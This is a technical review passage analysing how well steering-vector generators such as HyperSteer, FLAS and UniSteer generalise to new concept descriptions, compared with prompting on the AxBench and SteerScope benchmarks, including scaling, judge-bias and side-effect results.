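Most AxBench labels describe text that mentions a subject or contains certain words or symbols. A new kind of concept calls for a different kind of response. A personality trait such as deference is a manner of responding, and a multi-part instruction might require a short, polite answer that ends with a question. A refusal policy, such as answering questions about drugs for pets but not for people, differs even more from AxBench's concepts because the right response depends on the request. In AxBench's training data for generators, every response contains the concept.

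The base model can also be new, but none of these generators works on a new base model without retraining. The residual stream has 2,304 numbers in the smaller Gemma and 2,560 in Qwen3-4B, so a generator built for one doesn't fit the other. Even when the lengths match, there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same directions for the same concepts. Sun and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues all trained a separate generator for each base model.

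Every test label describes a direction that an autoencoder found in a Gemma model, which may make these concepts unusually easy to steer in Gemma. Jin and colleagues kept the same labels when they tested FLAS on Qwen, and it still did well on held-out concepts, so the method can work with labels that came from a different model.

The table shows which kinds of novelty each evaluation covered.

| Evaluation | New user prompts | New labels from the same list | New kinds of concept |
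|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer's own tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| FLAS's own tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| UniSteer's own tests | Yes | Unclear | Partly |
| HyperSteer and FLAS, tested by Yang and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

Yang and colleagues, in the last row, ran the broadest independent comparison of steering methods but missed an opportunity to test how well generators handle new descriptions, an ability most of the other methods lack. They trained both generators on AxBench's 500-concept set and tested them on the same concepts, and they measured generalization with user prompts in other languages.

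### From held-in to held-out concepts

The held-in and held-out tests both use new user prompts, so the difference between a generator's two scores estimates how much worse it performs on a concept when it hasn't been trained on that concept.

| Generator | Base model | Held-in | Held-out | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, description only | Gemma 2 2B | 0.512 | 0.373 | 27% |
| HyperSteer, joint text | Gemma 2 2B | 0.547 | 0.480 | 12% |
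| HyperSteer, cross-attention | Gemma 2 2B | 0.742 | 0.608 | 18% |
| FLAS | Gemma 2 2B | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1% |
| HyperSteer, description only | Gemma 2 9B | 0.751 | 0.633 | 16% |
| HyperSteer, joint text | Gemma 2 9B | 0.842 | 0.760 | 10% |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | Gemma 2 9B | 1.091 | 0.934 | 14% |
| FLAS | Gemma 2 9B | 1.185 | 1.113 | 6% |

These drops are meaningful only if the two sets of concepts are about equally difficult. Prompting scores provide a check because prompting involves no training on either set. In Sun and colleagues' tests, prompting scored 0.731 on the held-in concepts and 0.762 on the held-out ones with the smaller Gemma, and 1.075 and 1.091 with the larger. The held-out concepts seem no harder, and perhaps slightly easier, so HyperSteer's real loss may be a little larger than the table shows.

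Of HyperSteer's versions, the joint-text one loses the smallest share of its score on new concepts, but the cross-attention one still scores much higher on them, so a small drop doesn't necessarily mean a good result.

FLAS's scores drop far less than HyperSteer's between held-in and held-out concepts. In HyperSteer's own small ablation, the gap was 0.158 for a generator with 2 blocks and 0.110 for one with 20. Because the larger generator lost less, this result suggests that FLAS's advantage doesn't come from having less room to memorize training concepts, even though it has 98 million trainable parameters and HyperSteer has 2.6 billion.

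The training procedure is another possible explanation. FLAS keeps its concept encoder frozen, so training can't adapt the encoding of descriptions to the training concepts. Jin and colleagues also stopped training early and kept the version with the lowest validation loss, whereas Sun and colleagues report using a fixed three passes through the data. Nobody has tested these differences separately.

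The two papers also used different held-out concepts. According to Jin and colleagues, AxBench defines a held-out test, but its developers never released the list of withheld concepts. Jin and colleagues therefore made their own list by withholding 500 concepts chosen by a random permutation. They tested on 100 of these and on 100 training concepts, and published both lists with their code.

With only 100 concepts, some of the difference between scores is due to chance. The standard error of FLAS's held-out average on the smaller Gemma is 0.024. If the held-in average is equally uncertain, the gap of 0.010 between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.034. The true gap could then be zero or as large as 0.08, which is well below HyperSteer's gap of 0.134.

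Jin and colleagues checked whether testing on 100 concepts gives about the same average as testing on all 500. On the full list, FLAS averaged 1.003. Five samples of 100 gave averages between 0.994 and 1.023. When they repeatedly drew 100 concepts at random from the 500, 95% of the averages fell between 0.964 and 1.041. A sample of 100 is therefore large enough to rule out an unlucky draw as the reason for FLAS's lead over HyperSteer, but too small to show whether a difference of 0.02 between two variants of FLAS is real.

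The paper describes the five samples as disjoint, so together they should use each of the 500 concepts once and have the same average as the full list. But their combined average is 1.010, while the full list's is 1.003. Perhaps the samples overlapped or used separately generated responses. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because the full list's average and spread don't depend on the samples.

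### How much more training concepts help

Both generators do better on new concepts when trained on more concepts. Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on sets of between 10 and about 16,000 concepts, and the held-out score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of concepts. The cross-attention version scored higher at every set size.

Such a line has the form

S(n) = a + b · log₁₀(n)

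where n is the number of training concepts and b is the gain from ten times as many. Multiplying n by some factor always adds the same amount to the score. Going from 8,000 concepts to 16,000 therefore helps only as much as going from 10 to 20 did, although it takes 8,000 more concepts instead of 10 more.

Sun and colleagues don't give a value for b, but their results limit it. The cross-attention version ends at 0.608 on the smaller Gemma, and its score at 10 concepts can't have been below zero. If the line is accurate, b is at most

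0.608 / log₁₀(16,000 / 10) ≈ 0.19

Raising the score by another 0.1 would require multiplying the number of concepts by at least 10^(0.1/0.19), or about 3.4. A score of about 0.71 would require at least 54,000 concepts, and a score of about 0.81 at least 180,000. If the score started above zero, b would be smaller and these numbers would be even larger.

At AxBench's prices, example responses for 38,000 additional concepts would cost less than $170. The concepts are harder to find, because HyperSteer already uses all of those in AxBench. The formula also assumes that new concepts would be as varied as the old ones, so tens of thousands of reworded versions of the existing labels would probably add much less.

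Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on sets of nine, 500, about 1,900, about 5,500 and 16,000 concepts. With nine concepts, most held-out responses scored near zero. The average score rose with each larger set and passed 0.762, the score they use for prompting, between about 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. They see no sign that the improvement had stopped by 16,000.

FLAS also seems to gain more than HyperSteer from additional concepts. Its score rose from below 0.762 with 1,900 concepts to 1.015 with 16,000, a gain of at least 0.25 from about 8.6 times as many concepts. That is at least 0.27 per tenfold increase, compared with at most 0.19 for HyperSteer. The trend can't continue forever, since the maximum score is 2.

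When FLAS was trained on more concepts, most of its improvement came from higher scores for including the concept. Its relevance and fluency scores hardly changed. A FLAS model trained on few concepts therefore still answers the user's question readably, but often leaves out the concept. Increasing the flow time T substantially raised the concept score for the models trained on 500 or 1,900 concepts, so their steering may have been in roughly the right direction but too weak.

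These curves don't separate the number of concepts from the number of examples, because each new concept adds 72 responses. A fairer test would keep the total number of responses fixed and compare, say, 16,000 concepts with 72 responses each to 8,000 with 144. Yang and colleagues varied the number of examples per concept, but only for concepts in the training set. HyperSteer kept a fairly large share of its improvement with a few examples, while FLAS needed more. If the same is true of held-out concepts, a developer with a fixed budget for HyperSteer would gain more from adding concepts than from adding examples of each, though the choice is less clear for FLAS.

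Jin and colleagues averaged FLAS's scores for each of the 100 held-out concepts and reported how much these averages varied. This variation offers a clue about what the additional concepts do.

| Training concepts | Standard deviation across held-out concepts |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.364 |
| about 1,900 | 0.389 |
| about 5,500 | 0.305 |
| 16,000 | 0.241 |

Having only ten user prompts per concept makes some variation unavoidable, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. When that variation is removed, the spread falls from about 0.36 with 1,900 training concepts to 0.20 with 16,000.

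With a smaller training set, FLAS did well on some new concepts and badly on others. It may have done well where the training set contained a similar concept. If so, more training concepts would help partly by making a close match more likely, and the high scores with 16,000 training concepts would be partly due to how thoroughly those concepts cover the test concepts.

### How new the held-out labels are

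AxBench's labels tend to use the same few phrases. Four of the ten held-out labels that Sun and colleagues print begin with "references to", and two others contain "phrases related to". All ten describe something a text might contain, rather than an attitude or a way of treating the user.

Some labels describe almost the same concept. One of the ten is "instances of specific time references or moments within the text", and one of Jin and colleagues' examples from AxBench is "phrases indicating time indicators or duration". An answer that kept using expressions such as "last week" and "for two hours" would fit both labels.

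A random split does very little to keep such pairs on the same side. If researchers withhold 500 of 16,000 labels at random, and a withheld label has one close paraphrase in the list, that paraphrase will stay in the training set about 97% of the time. Jin and colleagues made this kind of split, and Sun and colleagues mention no step that removes similar labels. But Text-to-LoRA's developers removed training tasks that overlapped with their tests.

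A generator that has trained on a paraphrase of a held-out concept can reuse nearly the same intervention. This is still useful, since many users will want something close to a training concept. But it is more like flexible dictionary look-up than an ability to turn any description into an intervention, and the held-out scores don't distinguish between the two.

None of the papers on HyperSteer, FLAS or UniSteer measures this overlap. Sun and colleagues come closest. They looked for geometric structure among the vectors for a single concept, found none, and attributed this to the "high semantic similarity of the prompts" in their evaluation. It isn't clear whether they mean the user prompts or the concept descriptions.

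Researchers could easily measure the overlap by using a text-embedding model to find the training label most similar to each held-out label. They could then check whether held-out scores fall as that similarity falls. Wording alone might mislead, because "references to Java interfaces" and "references to legal terminology" start with the same words but have little else in common. Wu and colleagues have published ReFT-r1 vectors for many of AxBench's concepts, so researchers could also compare the vectors' directions as a second measure.

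Another test, which needs no retraining, would give FLAS the description of the training concept nearest to each held-out concept, then judge the response against the held-out concept. For example, FLAS might receive the label about duration in place of the one about time references. If scores barely changed, the exact wording of a held-out description would matter little, and most of the held-out score would come from similar training concepts. A large drop in scores would show that the generator uses what is specific to the new description.

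In the strictest version, researchers would group similar labels and put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. This also removes training concepts, which lowers scores by itself, so they would need a comparison generator trained with the same number of concepts removed at random. The difference between the two generators' scores would show how much the near-paraphrases contribute.

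### Concepts from other sources

A better split would still test only the kind of concept found in autoencoder labels. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their data is narrow and say that gathering concepts from people or other high-quality sources is a key priority. Jin and colleagues also leave broader collections of concepts to future work. As of October 2026, no published test of either generator appears to use descriptions from outside AxBench.

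UniSteer is both trained and tested on behaviors as well as AxBench concepts. The persona traits in its tests come from the same collection that supplied persona examples for training. For instructions with several constraints, Shi and colleagues trained on one part of the RECAST dataset and tested on another, so the test prompts may combine constraints in new ways, but the types of constraint also appear in training.

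TruthfulQA comes closest to testing an unfamiliar behavior, since Shi and colleagues used it only for evaluation. But they list truthfulness and hallucination among the behaviors in the training data, so a request to be truthful isn't a new kind of description for UniSteer. They don't say whether the ten AxBench test concepts were among the training concepts.

Leaving out one data source at a time could have shown more. For example, a version of UniSteer trained without persona data could be given the description "Be sycophantic". If it still made the base model flatter the user, it would have generalized to a new kind of behavior from its description, helped by whatever it had learned about helpfulness and constraints.

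SteerEval, an existing benchmark of behavioral concepts, would be a suitable outside list for testing HyperSteer and FLAS. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* They criticize AxBench for taking its concepts from autoencoder labels rather than explicit definitions of behavior, and for sampling its test prompts instead of writing them to suit each concept.

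SteerEval covers personality, sentiment and language features, with concepts at three levels of detail. The broadest level specifies what to express, the middle one how to express it, and the narrowest which words to use. In one personality series, the three concepts are expressing autonomy, expressing it through self-directed choice, and using the word "self-authored". Each domain has eight concepts per level, 72 in all. Each concept has 70 questions for training, 5 for validation and 30 for testing. Xu and colleagues used a language model to write the questions and then reword them so they wouldn't hint at the concept.

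The study tested difference in means, a vector from principal component analysis, and RePS, which trains a vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It didn't test a generator. On Gemma 2 9B, difference in means averaged 2.76 out of 4 at the broadest level and 0.07 at the narrowest, while RePS fell from 2.94 to 1.72.

These results would help in interpreting a test of generators. If FLAS failed to make Gemma write "self-authored", it might have used the description poorly, or steering at that layer might rarely produce a specific word. Testing a vector trained on the concept's own examples would help to tell these apart. If only the trained vector worked, the problem would probably be how FLAS used the description, but if both failed, the test would provide little evidence about unseen concepts.

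The generators might do best at different levels from the trained vectors. AxBench labels often name particular words or symbols, so an instruction to use "self-authored" may be closer to what FLAS has learned than an instruction to express autonomy. If so, FLAS would compare worst with a trained vector at the broadest level, where the trained vectors do well.

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) uses another possible source of test concepts, an existing list of 512 in five classes: things people fear, subjects in which someone could be an expert, personas, moods, and places people love. Testing on this list could show whether a generator distinguishes mentioning a subject from taking an attitude towards it. A generator trained on labels such as "references to spiders" might respond to "afraid of spiders" by making the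 model talk about spiders calmly. The benchmark's scoring would need to change, because it takes the highest score for each question from several steering strengths, which gives a method several chances to succeed.

Neither test would require training a new generator, because the published ones could take the new descriptions unchanged. SteerEval's 72 concepts have 2,160 test questions in total, fewer than half the 5,000 responses that Jin and colleagues generated to check their sample. Wu and colleagues note that their benchmark accepts any list of concept descriptions, so the new concepts could also get AxBench-style scores.

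## How the generators score against prompting

Prompting needs no training, so it is the only method in AxBench's original comparison that can be tested on the same held-out concepts as a generator. The table gives AxBench scores on these concepts, with the generators steering at layer 20.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.608 | 0.934 |
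| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |

The scores for prompting and HyperSteer come from Sun and colleagues, and those for FLAS come from Jin and colleagues. HyperSteer scores lower than prompting on both models. FLAS scores highest on both, but its lead is very small on the larger one. Both teams describe their results more favorably than these scores justify.

### HyperSteer's claim to match prompting

Sun and colleagues write in their abstract that HyperSteer performs "on par with steering-via-prompting". This holds for held-in concepts, where HyperSteer scored 0.011 higher than prompting on the smaller Gemma model and 0.016 higher on the larger. On held-out concepts, it scored 0.154 lower on the smaller model and 0.157 lower on the larger, which is 20% and 14% below prompting's score.

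The preceding sentence in the abstract is about concepts never seen in training, so a reader could easily assume this claim covers them too. In the results section, Sun and colleagues concede that HyperSteer "falls slightly behind prompting", although a gap of a fifth of the score seems more than slight.

Matching prompting on held-in concepts has little practical value. Someone who knew the 500 concepts in advance could ask GPT-4o-mini to write a steering instruction for each, instead of training a generator with 2.6 billion parameters. HyperSteer also benefited from a search over steering strengths, which prompting lacks.

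### FLAS's claim to beat prompting

Jin and colleagues call FLAS the first learned steering method to "consistently outperform prompting" on AxBench. The evidence is strong on the smaller Gemma, where FLAS leads prompting by 0.253, a third of prompting's score. That lead is far larger than 0.038, the amount by which an average over 100 concepts might differ from the average over all 500.

On the larger Gemma, the lead is only 0.022, which is smaller than the sampling range of 0.038 that Jin and colleagues measured on the smaller model. They did not measure the range on the larger model. It may differ there, but it would have to be about half as wide for the lead to exceed it.

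The two scores also come from different concepts, because Jin and colleagues copied the prompting scores from HyperSteer's paper and tested FLAS on their own list. Prompting scores vary from one list to another even when nothing else changes. Wu and colleagues scored prompting on separate lists for two layers of each model, although the choice of layer makes no difference to prompting. Together with the held-out list, that gives three prompting scores per model:

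| Concept list | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench, earlier layer | 0.698 | 1.075 |
| AxBench, later layer | 0.731 | 1.072 |
| HyperSteer's held-out list | 0.762 | 1.091 |

On the larger Gemma, the three scores differ by up to 0.019, nearly as much as FLAS's lead over prompting. That lead could be due entirely to prompting being tested on a slightly harder list, or FLAS on a slightly easier one.

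The obvious remedy is to run prompting on FLAS's own test concepts. Jin and colleagues did this for a handful of case studies, and covering all 100 concepts would have taken only 1,000 responses per model. But 100 concepts are probably too few to detect a lead of 0.022. When they compared variants of FLAS concept by concept, the differences had standard errors of about 0.02, so that lead would be roughly one standard error. With all 500 held-out concepts, the standard error would fall to about 0.009, and the lead would probably be detectable. These estimates optimistically assume that the difference between FLAS and prompting varies no more from concept to concept than the difference between two variants of FLAS.

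FLAS's lead on held-in concepts is larger, at 0.294 on the smaller model and 0.110 on the larger. The 0.110 lead is more convincing than the held-out lead, but it also relies on a copied prompting score, and it isn't evidence that FLAS beats prompting on a new description.

Response length could also affect the scores. Jin and colleagues allow up to 256 tokens per response for FLAS, while AxBench allows 128. A longer response has more room for the concept to appear but also for the text to deteriorate, so it isn't clear whether the extra length raises or lowers the score.

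Unlike HyperSteer, FLAS had no search over strengths for each concept, so its lead over HyperSteer would probably grow if both got the same tuning. This matters less for the comparison with prompting, which also used no tuning.

### GPT-4o-mini's three jobs

GPT-4o-mini writes the training responses and the steering instructions, and also judges the results. With prompting, Gemma gets an instruction from GPT-4o-mini but answers in its own style, whereas a generator is trained to make Gemma write like GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini gives higher scores to text in its own style, as Sun and colleagues suspect, the generators benefit more than prompting does.

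The generators may also learn how GPT-4o-mini interprets the labels. One of FLAS's case studies pairs the concept "punctuation and formatting markers in the text" with a user prompt about making holidays more eco-friendly. GPT-4o-mini interpreted the label as text *about* punctuation, although it could also describe text with many such markers, and wrote an instruction for Gemma to mention how punctuation affects communication. The prompted model instead wrote a numbered list with bold headings and scored 0 for the concept. The FLAS response advised readers to use commas to separate actions and scored 1. FLAS could learn this kind of interpretation from 72 examples for each of thousands of labels, while the prompted model had one paragraph of instructions.

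Another case suggests that the line between a 0 and a 1 is uncertain. The concept was phrases indicating time or duration, and the user wanted a proposal for a ghostwriting client. The prompted response included the phrase "For years, we've helped authors" and received a 0. FLAS's response began with "Over the years" and mentioned "the initial moments of interest", and it received a 1. With that one-mark difference, the prompted response had an AxBench score of 0 and FLAS's response had 1.2.

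Jin and colleagues chose six such cases, and prompting scored zero in all of them. Cases like these are easy to find on the smaller Gemma, where prompting's average of 0.762 means that at least 24% of its responses scored zero, by the same arithmetic as before. The FLAS responses satisfy the judge, but a user might not like them. When the concept was advice on communication, the steered model answered a question about comparing strings in Java by likening a misused operator to "a conversation where intentions are overlooked".

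Wu and colleagues compared the judge with people when they built AxBench. Five participants each rated 30 steered responses from the larger Gemma, covering six methods. Different participants' ratings correlated at 0.57, and the judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58. GPT-4o-mini therefore agrees with people only moderately, about as well as they agree with each other. The check predates both generators, so it doesn't show whether the judge is too generous to text from a model trained to write like GPT-4o-mini. Having people or an unrelated model rate a few hundred responses from FLAS and prompting would test this directly.

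### A wider test of side effects

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues released SteerScope, a much broader set of tests than AxBench. It compares 23 methods on both Gemma models. Nineteen of them change activations, including HyperSteer and FLAS. The other four are LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompting. Yang and colleagues list UniSteer in their catalogue of methods but did not test it.

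DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the training responses and the steering instructions, and GPT-4o-mini served only as the judge, so the generators no longer learned from the judge's writing.

SteerScope separates the desired effect from the side effects. The desired effect is AxBench's concept mark. For the side effects, Yang and colleagues steer the model towards a concept and measure what else changes:

| Area | Measures |
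|---|---|
| Language | fluency |
| Following the request | relevance to the user prompt; IFEval, which checks explicit instructions |
| Ability | MMLU (general knowledge), SuperGLUE (language understanding), MATH (easy problems only) |
| Bias | BBQ, with separate scores for ambiguous and unambiguous questions |
| Safety | share of harmful requests answered; share of harmless requests refused |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA |

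To combine these eleven measures, they divide each loss by the length of its scale:

loss = (unsteered score − steered score) / range of the scale

The sign is reversed for measures where a lower number is better, such as bias. If relevance falls from 2.0 to 1.5 on its scale of 0 to 2, the loss is 0.25. If MMLU accuracy falls from 55% to 50%, the loss is 0.05. The composite side effect is the average of the eleven losses, so a composite of 0.10 means that the measures got worse by 10% of their ranges on average.

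Most steering methods have an adjustable strength, and each setting gives a different concept mark and composite side effect, while prompting gives only one of each. Yang and colleagues found no activation method, at any strength, that had both a higher concept mark and a smaller composite side effect than prompting on either model.

This leaves prompting unbeaten overall, but some methods express the concept more strongly and have larger side effects. A-PSR, which learns a separate intervention for each concept and applies it at every layer, raised the concept mark by 1.20 on the smaller Gemma and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Someone who needs a very strong effect might accept those side effects.

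The result also depends on how much each side effect matters to the user. To test this, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven measures. When every combination of weights was equally likely, prompting remained unbeaten in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger. When they favored draws that put most of the weight on a few measures, the figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. A user who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a method that beats prompting on both counts.

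The choice of measures may favor prompting. For five of the eleven (MMLU, SuperGLUE, TruthfulQA and the two BBQ scores), Yang and colleagues compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers instead of having it write a response. An instruction to mention legal terminology can have little effect on Gemma's choice between A and B, while a steering vector changes the activations regardless of the task. This would be an advantage of prompting in everyday use, since a good intervention should leave unrelated work alone. But it means that the composite partly measures how little an intervention affects unrelated tasks, as well as how much it damages a written answer.

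### How the generators did in SteerScope

Yang and colleagues plot the generators' composite side effects but don't tabulate them. They tabulate relevance and fluency for 50 concepts in an experiment on user prompts in several languages. The table below shows how these scores change from the unsteered model on the English prompts. The first prompting row uses an instruction that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for each concept, and the fixed-template row uses a standard sentence with the concept's description inserted.

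| Base model | Method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | AxBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Prompting | +0.957 | −0.111 | −0.014 | +0.844 |
| 2B | Fixed template | +0.765 | −0.304 | −0.019 | +0.601 |
| 2B | HyperSteer | +0.793 | −0.343 | −0.156 | +0.584 |
| 2B | FLAS | +1.061 | −0.671 | −0.146 | +0.615 |
| 2B | A-PSR | +1.312 | −0.484 | −0.068 | +0.947 |
| 9B | Prompting | +1.084 | −0.038 | −0.042 | +1.028 |
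| 9B | Fixed template | +1.453 | −0.514 | +0.026 | +0.985 |
| 9B | HyperSteer | +1.246 | −0.442 | −0.092 | +0.913 |
| 9B | FLAS | +1.150 | −0.412 | −0.183 | +0.854 |
| 9B | A-PSR | +1.410 | −0.198 | −0.104 | +1.180 |

Both generators trail prompting on the AxBench score, even though these concepts were in their training set. On the larger Gemma, they express the concept more strongly than prompting does, but their responses lose more than ten times as much relevance. FLAS shows the same pattern on the smaller model. The larger problem in these cases is that the responses focus on the concept at the expense of the user's question, which the AxBench score alone doesn't show.

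On the smaller model, the losses in relevance and fluency, divided by the range of the scale and by eleven, contribute about 0.037 to the composite for FLAS, 0.023 for HyperSteer and 0.006 for prompting.

A-PSR beats prompting on the AxBench score, by 0.103 on the smaller model and 0.152 on the larger. However, it needs training for each new concept, so it can't replace a generator. It also learns from the steering instructions that the prompting baseline uses, so its success depends partly on prompting.

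In its own paper, FLAS led prompting by 0.294 on held-in concepts with the smaller Gemma, but here it trails by 0.229. HyperSteer went from a lead of 0.011 to a deficit of 0.260. These drops could be partly due to losing the advantage of training on text the judge generated, but Yang and colleagues also changed several other things.

The most important difference is the number of training concepts, which fell from about 16,000 to 500. FLAS needs thousands of training concepts to outscore prompting on held-out concepts, but SteerScope tests the generators on concepts they have already seen, which should remove much of the disadvantage of having fewer. Some of it may remain, because more varied training might make a generator better at working any concept into an answer. Together, the differences could raise or lower the generators' scores.

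FLAS also kept its original limit of 80,000 training steps, which allows about two passes through the data with the larger concept set and about 71 with 500 concepts. Unless training stopped early, FLAS therefore had far more opportunity to memorize its training responses with 500 concepts.

HyperSteer's generator had only four layers, compared with 22 and 34 in the original versions. This probably did little harm on the smaller Gemma, where HyperSteer's own tests found that a four-layer generator kept 97% of a 20-layer generator's held-in score. There is no such test for the larger Gemma.

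Yang and colleagues chose the steering strength more strictly than AxBench did. They used one strength per method for every concept, although they picked it on the same prompts that produced the main scores. For HyperSteer, the best of fourteen settings was exactly 1 on both models, which leaves the generated vector unchanged. The generator had evidently learned roughly the right magnitude, so a user could probably skip the search over strengths. For FLAS, the best flow times were 2.5 on the smaller model and 2 on the larger, close to the value Jin and colleagues used.

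A useful next step would be to run SteerScope on generators trained with all 16,000 concepts, once with GPT-4o-mini's responses and once with DeepSeek's. That would separate the effect of the smaller training set from the effect of which model wrote the responses.

### A prompt with no writer

Jin and colleagues object that AxBench's prompting baseline has a hidden dependence on a more capable model, which writes an instruction for each concept. The objection is fair, but it also applies to FLAS, since GPT-4o-mini wrote all its training responses. The fixed template needs no other model and no training, and it uses exactly the same description as a generator. It tells the base model that it "must answer the question with content related to" the description, even if the result doesn't make sense.

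On the smaller Gemma, the template's AxBench gain of 0.601 falls between HyperSteer's 0.584 and FLAS's 0.615, but differences this small among 50 concepts mean little. On the larger Gemma, the template scores higher than both generators and comes close to the instructions that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote. In another of Yang and colleagues' experiments, with different sampling settings, the two kinds of prompt had nearly equal gains on the larger model, 1.061 and 1.062.

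Like the generators, the template raises the concept score but lowers relevance, and on the larger Gemma both changes are bigger than with either generator. Gemma seems to follow the instruction to include related content very literally. DeepSeek's instructions lead to a lower concept score than the template but keep the answer on topic, so a good prompt writer mostly improves the balance between concept and relevance.

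The difference between the models may also help explain FLAS's success in its own paper. The smaller Gemma often fails to follow a steering instruction, which leaves room for a method that doesn't depend on instruction following. The larger Gemma follows instructions better, and most of FLAS's lead disappears. If this trend continues with stronger base models, a generator would have to improve as fast as prompting to keep up. Neither generator has results on a model larger than 9 billion parameters, so this is a guess.

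### User prompts in other languages

Yang and colleagues measured how much of each method's effect carries over to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish by dividing its average gain in AxBench score in those languages by its gain in English.

| Method | 2B: English | 2B: other | 2B: share kept | 9B: English | 9B: other | 9B: share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.844 | 0.846 | 1.00 | 1.028 | 0.978 | 0.95 |
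| Fixed template | 0.601 | 0.591 | 0.98 | 0.985 | 0.848 | 0.86 |
| HyperSteer | 0.584 | 0.335 | 0.57 | 0.913 | 0.698 | 0.76 |
| FLAS | 0.615 | 0.262 | 0.43 | 0.854 | 0.597 | 0.70 |

On the smaller Gemma, prompting loses nothing, while both generators lose around half their effect. FLAS loses over half its gain in concept score. HyperSteer keeps its gain, but its loss of relevance doubles, from 0.343 to 0.721, and its loss of fluency nearly triples, from 0.156 to 0.446. This may be because HyperSteer learned from English responses, so its vectors push the model towards English wording as well as the concept. A response that mixed Korean and English would then mention the right concept but read badly. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the steered model switched languages, which would be a simple way to check this.

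Some methods that don't use a generator have the same problem. Difference in means kept 46% of its effect on the smaller model, and ReFT-r1 kept 66%. A-PSR kept 92%, so an activation method can carry over well. Acting at every layer and adjusting its strength to each token may help A-PSR do this.

Both generators keep more of their effect on the larger Gemma. FLAS still expresses the concept nearly as strongly as in English, and its losses now resemble HyperSteer's, with relevance falling by 0.708 instead of 0.412. Prompting still scores well above both.

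### Fewer examples per concept

HyperSteer copes better than FLAS with few examples per concept, and one of the experiments by Yang and colleagues shows by how much. They trained the methods on 24 labeled examples per concept in place of the full 144 and averaged the gains in AxBench score over five different selections of examples:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.785 | 1.062 |
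| HyperSteer | 0.251 | 0.714 |
| FLAS | 0.053 | 0.171 |

On the smaller model, HyperSteer keeps roughly 43% of its full gain from the English results in the language experiment, and FLAS keeps about 9%. On the larger model, they keep roughly 78% and 20%, respectively. These shares are approximate because the two experiments used different user prompts and sampling settings.

The test may understate how well FLAS can perform. Yang and colleagues kept the flow time that worked best with the full data, but Jin and colleagues had found that a longer flow time helps a FLAS model trained on few concepts. A longer flow time could also help a model trained on few examples.

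It also doesn't measure what a user needs for a new concept, since a trained generator needs only the description. The results matter more to whoever builds the training set.

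## Whether steering from a description keeps an advantage over prompting

AxBench scores alone give little reason to choose a generator over prompting. HyperSteer scores below prompting on new concepts, and FLAS clearly beats prompting only on the smaller Gemma model. The remaining case for steering is that it has practical advantages the benchmark doesn't measure. Researchers usually claim these advantages for steering in general, and it isn't obvious that they carry over to a network that generates the intervention from a written description.

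Wu and colleagues describe steering as a possible route to "lightweight and interpretable control" and note that users can get around prompts with jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. Sun and colleagues add that models forget instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, point to prompt injection, in which text in the input overrides the intended behavior. Yang and colleagues value steering mainly for its adjustable strength. Steering also adds nothing to the input, so it takes up none of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

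### The argument that a generator is another form of prompting

Like prompting, generators start from a sentence, so they lack an advantage that older steering methods had. Heyman and Vandeputte note that it can be difficult or even impossible to write a prompt that reliably produces a given behavior. Someone who had 72 letters in a distinctive style could use difference in means to build a vector for that style without being able to describe it, but a generator would need the description.

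Later text can contradict a prompt because both are in the model's context. A hypernetwork keeps the description out of that context by turning it into a steering intervention, which could matter when a user tries to override an instruction.

A generator also has to interpret the concept description. HyperSteer does this with a modified copy of Gemma about as large as the base model, so a second Gemma seems to do the work that the base model would do under prompting. A generator doesn't need to be that large, since FLAS has only 98 million trained parameters on the smaller Gemma.

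FLAS answers the objection about size, but it works more like prompting than HyperSteer does. When an instruction is in the prompt, each later token gets information from it through attention. FLAS's cross-attention gives each token information from the concept description in much the same way, but at a single layer and with weights trained for the purpose, whereas a prompted model does this at every layer with its ordinary weights.

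HyperSteer and FLAS also learn from responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote when prompted. Sun and colleagues call GPT-4o-mini the "teacher" and Gemma the weaker "student". In effect, training transfers to Gemma some of what prompting achieves in GPT-4o-mini.

This might explain why FLAS's lead over prompting is much larger on the smaller Gemma. Both models have the same teacher, but the smaller one is further behind it and so has more to gain. This is an inference, and one SteerScope result counts against it: FLAS trailed prompting on the smaller Gemma even with the more capable DeepSeek-V3.2 as its teacher. But FLAS had far fewer training concepts in that comparison, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote the prompting instructions, so a benefit from the stronger teacher could have been hidden. A better test would be to train FLAS on responses from several models of different ability and keep everything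 else the same.

Researchers use a prompted model as the teacher because it is convenient, but a generator could also learn from responses written by people. UniSteer already learns partly from existing conversations. A generator that learns from a prompted model isn't limited to what prompting achieves, because researchers can discard the responses in which prompting failed.

### Steering designed to imitate prompting

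Heyman and Vandeputte, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, treat prompting as a kind of activation steering that the model performs on itself. To measure its effect, they first generate a response to a question that comes with an instruction, such as one asking for sycophancy. They then run the model over that response twice, once with the instruction in the input and once without it, and subtract the activations at each token i:

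Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the instruction) − hᵢ(without the instruction)

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. If the instruction changes one token's activation from (1, 3) to (4, 3), then Δ is (3, 0) for that token. If it changes the next token's activation from (2, 5) to (2.1, 5), Δ is (0.1, 0). The two changes have the same direction, but the first is thirty times as large.

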